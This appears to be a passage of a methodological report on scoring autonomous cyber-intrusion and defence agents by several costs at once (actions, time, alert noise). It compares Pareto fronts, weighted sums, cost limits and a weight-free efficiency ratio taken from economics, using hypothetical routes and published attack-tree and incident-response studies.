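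No known method computes the front quickly in general. Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Search* that even deciding whether a single route is on the front is NP-hard. Bökler and Mutzel (2016), in *Tree-Deletion Pruning in Label-Correcting Algorithms for the Multiobjective Shortest Path Problem*, cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the front in time polynomial in the combined size of the network and the front, even with only two costs. Even a short front can therefore take very long to compute.

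If the exact search takes too long, an approximate front may be enough. With a tolerance of 10%, the approximate front contains, for every route on the true front, a route that is at most 10% higher on each cost. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) credits Hansen and Warburton with methods that find such a front in polynomial time when the number of costs is fixed. The *Multi-Objective Search* survey reports that these methods are often too slow in practice for graphs with about 10,000 positions, and describes faster ones based on A\*. Most test networks have far fewer positions.

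### Cost and damage in attack trees

Security researchers already use Pareto fronts to analyse attack trees. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) compares what an attack costs the attacker with the damage it does. In its example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 and does $200,000 of damage, while a break-in costs 2 and does $10,000, so the cyberattack dominates the break-in. Doing both costs 3 and does $210,000. Breaking in and destroying the production robot costs 5 and does $310,000. The front consists of doing nothing, the cyberattack alone, and these two combinations.

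Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga include attacks that fail to reach the final goal, because these can still do damage. Evaluators of intrusion agents could do the same, counting milestones reached instead of damage. A failed run has no cost ratio, but it could still be on this front if no other run dominated it. For example, a run that captured two machines in 20 actions would be dominated by one that captured three in 20.

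Finding the front of cost and damage is hard in general, because even the simplest version of the problem is NP-complete. For attack trees in which no step serves two purposes, the researchers work upwards from the single steps, keeping a set of attacks at each node and recording whether each attack reaches it. An attack that looks worse than another stays in the set if it reaches the node and the other doesn't, since it may do more damage further up. On their test cases, this method cut the computing time from several hours to less than 0.1 seconds. The method fails when a step serves two purposes, like the mail server that provided both a password and a foothold, because it would count the step's cost twice. For graphs with such steps, they translate the problem into integer linear programming, a standard form for which solvers exist.

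Other studies compare different pairs of quantities. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) compares the defender's choice of defences with the attacker's best response to it. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) compares an attacker's cost with the probability of causing the failure. All three studies assess systems, so they give methods for computing a front of attacks but do not score agents.

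### Weighted sums

A front usually leaves several agents unranked. To rank them, an evaluator can merge the costs into a weighted sum. For actions and noise, the sum is

λ × actions + (1 − λ) × noise

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only noise counts, and at λ = 1 only actions count. The table divides each agent's sum by that of the cheapest route for the same λ.

| λ | Cheapest route | Its sum | X | Y | Z |
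|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Route 3 | 4 | 4.50 | **1.00** | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | Route 3 | 6.5 | 2.42 | **1.00** | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | Routes 1 and 3 | 9 | 1.50 | **1.00** | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | Route 1 | 7.5 | 1.50 | 1.53 | **1.40** |
| 1 | Route 1 | 6 | **1.50** | 2.33 | 1.83 |

Route 3 has the lowest sum when λ is below 0.5, and Route 1 has the lowest when λ is above 0.5. Route 2 never has the lowest sum, although no route dominates it. It comes closest at λ = 0.5, where its sum is 10 and the sums for Routes 1 and 3 are 9. An agent that follows Route 2 perfectly therefore has a ratio of at least 10/9, or about 1.11, and would appear to waste at least 11% whatever the evaluator's preferences.

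Z is still the most efficient of the three agents, with the lowest ratio, when λ is between about 0.63 and 0.82, even though it didn't take the cheapest route for those weights. X took that route but made a mistake on it, and Y took a route with many more actions.

Routes like Route 2 can make up most of a front. The *Heuristic-Search Approaches* survey calls routes that are the cheapest under some weighted sum "extreme solutions". On one road map of New York, the full front was on average 17 times as large as the set of extreme solutions, and on a larger map it was 168 times as large. A weighted sum could therefore select only a small part of the front on road maps like these, though attack graphs may behave differently.

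The value of λ also depends on the units. If evaluators double every noise score, which changes nothing about the network, the λ at which Route 1 becomes cheaper than Route 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.67. An evaluator using λ = 0.6 would then find that Route 3 is the cheapest instead of Route 1. A weighted sum therefore suits costs with a known exchange rate, such as model calls and rented computers, which both have a price in dollars. Actions and noise have no such price, and the *Multi-Objective Search* survey notes that reliable information about acceptable trade-offs is often unavailable in advance.

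### A sweep for defending agents

Evaluators who can't settle on one weight can report the result for every weight, as Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) did in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They tested agents that defend a network. An automated attack tool had two hours to spread through a network of 37 virtual machines, and the defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

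The score has two parts. The attack cost rises while the attacker controls a machine, according to ratings of how much the machine's confidentiality and integrity matter. The defence cost rises while the defender keeps a machine shut down or cut off, according to a rating of its availability. The table gives the average of each cost in the sessions with simulated office workers, whose ordinary activity sets off false alerts. The guided attacker headed for one machine by the fastest path, while the exploratory one chose its targets more randomly.

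| Defender | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |
| Learning agent, trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Learning agent, trained without them | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |

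Nyberg and colleagues multiplied the attack cost by 1 − α and the defence cost by α, and varied α from 0 to 1. By their formula, only the attack cost counts at α = 0, but in the text they describe this end as the one where only availability counts. To avoid the ambiguity, the figures below give the attack cost's share of the total weight, and are calculated from their averages.

Against the guided attacker, all five defenders are on the front, because attack cost falls and defence cost rises with each row down the table. Each is also the best choice for some range of shares: doing nothing up to 52%, people from 52% to 87%, the learning agent trained with false alerts from 87% to 96%, the fixed rule from 96% to 99%, and the other learning agent above that. The last two boundaries are unreliable because the attack costs of the last three defenders differ by less than they vary between sessions.

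Against the exploratory attacker, the people dominate all three active automated defenders, and doing nothing beats the people only if attack cost has less than about a tenth of the weight. The people barely beat the second learning agent on attack cost, at 1,806 against 1,815, and only two people faced this attacker. Their defence cost, however, is less than a tenth of that agent's.

A sweep can also show how much a conclusion depends on the test conditions. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that the attack cost would have to be roughly 30% higher before any automated agent was worth using against the guided attacker. Their averages put the required increase at about 25% without the simulated workers. With the workers, the attack cost would have to count about 3.4 times as much, because false alerts raised the learning agent's defence cost from 1,541 to 4,157.

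The same calculation would work for an intrusion agent's actions and noise if evaluators published the two separately. It would also have the weakness of weighted sums, because a route like Route 2 would not have the lowest weighted sum at any point of the sweep.

### Merging the ratios

Evaluators can also calculate a cost ratio for each kind of cost and merge the ratios. The ratios have no units, because each cost is divided by its own optimum. The table applies three merging rules to the agents' ratios by actions, minutes and noise. For X, these ratios are 1.50, 2.50 and 4.50. The last column gives the lowest score any route can achieve without waste.

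| Merging rule | X | Y | Z | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 4.50 | 2.33 | **2.25** | 2.25 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.83 | **1.61** | 1.69 | 1.61 |
| Geometric mean | 2.56 | **1.52** | 1.60 | 1.52 |

Z is the most efficient agent by the largest ratio, and Y is the most efficient by either mean. The largest ratio depends only on the agent's worst cost, so Z could have taken 13 actions and 67 minutes and still scored 2.25. The means let a good result on one cost make up for a bad one on another.

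No route on this network reaches the ideal point, so 1 is not the best possible score under any of the rules. Z made no mistakes and took the route whose largest ratio is as small as possible, but a reader who compared its score with 1 would conclude that the route cost more than twice as much as necessary.

Dividing each score by the best possible score corrects this. Using the largest ratio, X then scores 2.00, Y 1.04 and Z 1.00. The division doesn't change the agents' order on one network, but it affects averages over several. The best possible score is 1 on a network where one route is cheapest by every cost, and higher where the costs conflict. Without the division, an agent would get a worse average just because it faced more networks with conflicting costs.

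The geometric mean ranks agents in the same order whatever the optima are, as it does when pooling tasks. Here, that order is the same as ranking by actions × minutes × noise. But the geometric mean has no meaning if any of these three is zero, as when an agent sets off no alerts.

The geometric mean also counts overlapping costs more than once. If the evaluators add tool calls as a fourth cost, and tool calls are always proportional to actions, Y's geometric mean becomes 1.69 and Z's becomes 1.66. Z then overtakes Y, even though tool calls add no information.

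The four set-ups of Bouchari and colleagues that each solved 19 web challenges show the same effect. By the geometric mean of steps and seconds, the executor alone comes first, followed by Claude Code, the version with a planner, and the version with only an evaluator. Adding dollars leaves the executor first but moves Claude Code to last, because dollars rank the set-ups in the same order as steps, where Claude Code is already last. Anyone who combines ratios should use one measure for each thing that matters and drop the near-duplicates.

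### A limit on one cost

Evaluators can set a limit on one cost and minimise another instead of merging costs, but the result depends on the limit. With noise capped at 9 points, only Routes 2 and 3 are allowed, and Route 2 needs fewer actions. Z then scores 11/11 = 1.00 and Y scores 14/11 = 1.27, while X is excluded because it made 18 points of noise.

| Noise limit | Fewest actions on any allowed route | X | Y | Z |
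|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 14 | out | **1.00** | out |
| 9 to 11 | 11 | out | 1.27 | **1.00** |
| 12 to 17 | 6 | out | 2.33 | **1.83** |
| 18 or more | 6 | **1.50** | 2.33 | 1.83 |

A limit between 9 and 11 makes Route 2 the reference route, which no weighted sum of actions and noise can do. Every route on the front is the cheapest for some choice of limits, because if the limits on the other costs are set to that route's own totals, no cheaper route meets them.

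The algorithm that finds the front can search with a limit if it also discards any partial route that can't stay within that limit. With a noise limit of 9, it can drop Route 1 at A, where the attacker has already made 4 points of noise and must make at least 8 more. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve two versions of this problem for attack trees, finding either the most damaging attack within a budget or the cheapest attack that does a given amount of damage.

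A limit works best when it comes from outside the test. For example, a client may cap the number of requests per hour, or the defenders may investigate only after a certain number of alerts. An evaluator who invents the limit has as much freedom as one who invents λ, because a suitable limit can put any of X, Y and Z first.

A limit also treats an agent that barely exceeds it the same as one that far exceeds it. A limit of 17 would exclude both X and an agent with 180 points of noise. Reporting results at several limits reduces this problem. Anderson and colleagues suggested something similar for robots that may explore a building before the test. Evaluators would vary the exploration budget, for example 500, 1,000 and 2,000 metres, and an agent could aim to lead at every budget or at least to contribute to the Pareto front.

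Evaluators have to tell the agent about the limit beforehand. They should apply it to each run separately and count a breach as a failed run, because an agent that averages 9 points of noise may exceed 9 in half its runs.

### A ratio that needs no weights

The weight-free ratio compares the agent with one real route at a time, and needs neither weights nor a limit:

weight-free ratio = the largest value, over all routes, of the smallest agent-to-route ratio across the costs

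For intrusion agents this is a proposal, as no published evaluation appears to use it. The table works it out for X.

| Compared with | Actions | Minutes | Noise | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 9/6 = 1.50 | 75/60 = 1.25 | 18/12 = 1.50 | **1.25** |
| Route 2 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 75/30 = 2.50 | 18/9 = 2.00 | 0.82 |
| Route 3 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 75/45 = 1.67 | 18/4 = 4.50 | 0.64 |

The largest of the smallest values is 1.25, so X scores 1.25. Y and Z each score 1, from the comparison with the route they took. X's score means that each of its costs is at least 1.25 times Route 1's. Any weighted sum of X's costs is then also at least 1.25 times Route 1's, and the cheapest route can't cost more than Route 1. X's ratio to the cheapest route is therefore at least 1.25 for any choice of weights.

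As with a single cost, a score below 1 points to a mistake in the reference graph. X would score 0.82 if the evaluators had overlooked Route 1. An approximate front is good enough for the calculation. With a tolerance of 10%, the true ratio is between 1 and 1.1 times the result.

The idea comes from economics, where researchers compare firms that use several inputs, such as labour and machines. In 1957 the British economist Michael Farrell developed a rigorous analysis of the efficiency of business performance, according to Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell's *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (2004). *A new family of models with generalized orientation in data envelopment analysis* (2025) describes Farrell's score as the smallest factor by which a firm could multiply all its inputs and still produce the same output. An efficient firm scores 1 and a wasteful one scores less. For an attack,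 the inputs are the costs and the output is reaching the goal, so X's score would be 1/1.25 = 0.8.

Farrell's method compares a firm with mixtures of other firms as well as with real ones. Deprins, Simar and Tulkens (1984), in *Measuring labor-efficiency in post offices*, used Belgian postal data to compare Farrell's method with one that assumes only disposability, meaning that whatever a post office can do with certain inputs, it can also do with more. Tulkens (1993), in *On FDH efficiency analysis*, calls this second method the free disposal hull and applies it to bank branches, courts and urban transit. The free disposal hull compares each unit only with real units, as the weight-free ratio compares an agent only with real routes.

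Farrell's method and the free disposal hull score Z differently when only actions and noise count. A mixture of about 51% Route 1 and 49% Route 3 averages 9.9 actions and 8.1 points of noise. Z used 1.11 times as much of both, so Farrell's method gives it a ratio of 10/9, the lowest Z can reach under any weighted sum. The free disposal hull gives it 1. With all three costs, X scores 1.34 by Farrell's method and 1.25 by the free disposal hull.

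The free disposal hull is suited to grading a single run, because one attack can't be 51% of one route and 49% of another. Mixtures of routes would make sense for an attacker who breaks into many similar networks and cares only about average costs. Even then, average noise may be the wrong measure, because defenders respond to the noise of a particular attack.

The weight-free ratio misses waste that affects only some of the costs. Suppose an agent took Route 1 but wasted 3 actions that took no time and made no noise, for totals of 9 actions, 60 minutes and 12 points of noise. Route 1 dominates this run, but the run's weight-free ratio is 1 because its minutes and noise are at the minimum for that route. *Distance Functions and Generalized Means* (2021) describes the Färe–Lovell measure, which averages the possible reduction in each input separately. This run scores (6/9 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.89,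 where 1 is efficient, and X scores 0.71. But the average weights every cost equally, so the measure is no longer weight-free. A simpler remedy is to state next to each weight-free ratio whether any route dominates the run.

Many agents may score exactly 1. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) includes an example with three inputs and two outputs in which more than half of 17 supply chains receive a perfect score from the free disposal hull. Comparing agents only with each other, as economists do with firms, would make this worse, because X would also score 1. X's waste shows only when X is compared with the reference graph.

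### What to publish

The methods differ mainly in what the evaluators have to decide before they can use them.

| Method | What the evaluators have to decide | Leader among X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance between agents | which costs count | none |
| Weight-free ratio | which costs count | Y and Z, tied |
| Limit on noise, fewest actions | the limit, and which cost to minimise | Z at a limit of 9 |
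| Weighted sum of actions and noise | how many actions a point of noise is worth | Y at λ = 0.5 |
| Largest ratio | that only the worst cost matters | Z |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | that a 10% saving is worth the same on every cost | Y |

Evaluators should report the weight-free ratio alongside any other score, because it requires the fewest decisions and separates waste that no preference can justify from a choice between costs. It can't rank Y against Z, and no score should do so without more information about what the user wants. If a client has set a limit on one cost, evaluators can also report the ratio under that limit. If all the costs have a price in the same currency, evaluators can report a weighted sum.

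A leaderboard usually needs one number, but Anderson and colleagues encouraged researchers to publish other measures alongside theirs, including the number of collisions, the time taken and the energy used. For an intrusion agent, the equivalent would be a table with the success rate and a separate column for each cost. If the main score merges the costs, the evaluators should also publish the rule for combining them, its weights and the best score any route can reach under it.

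Readers with other preferences also need the costs of every run and of every route on the front, so they can apply their own weights or limits without repeating the test. They need each run's costs because averages don't show how often an agent stayed within a limit. For the routes on the front, total costs are enough, so evaluators who plan to reuse a network can keep its attack graph private.
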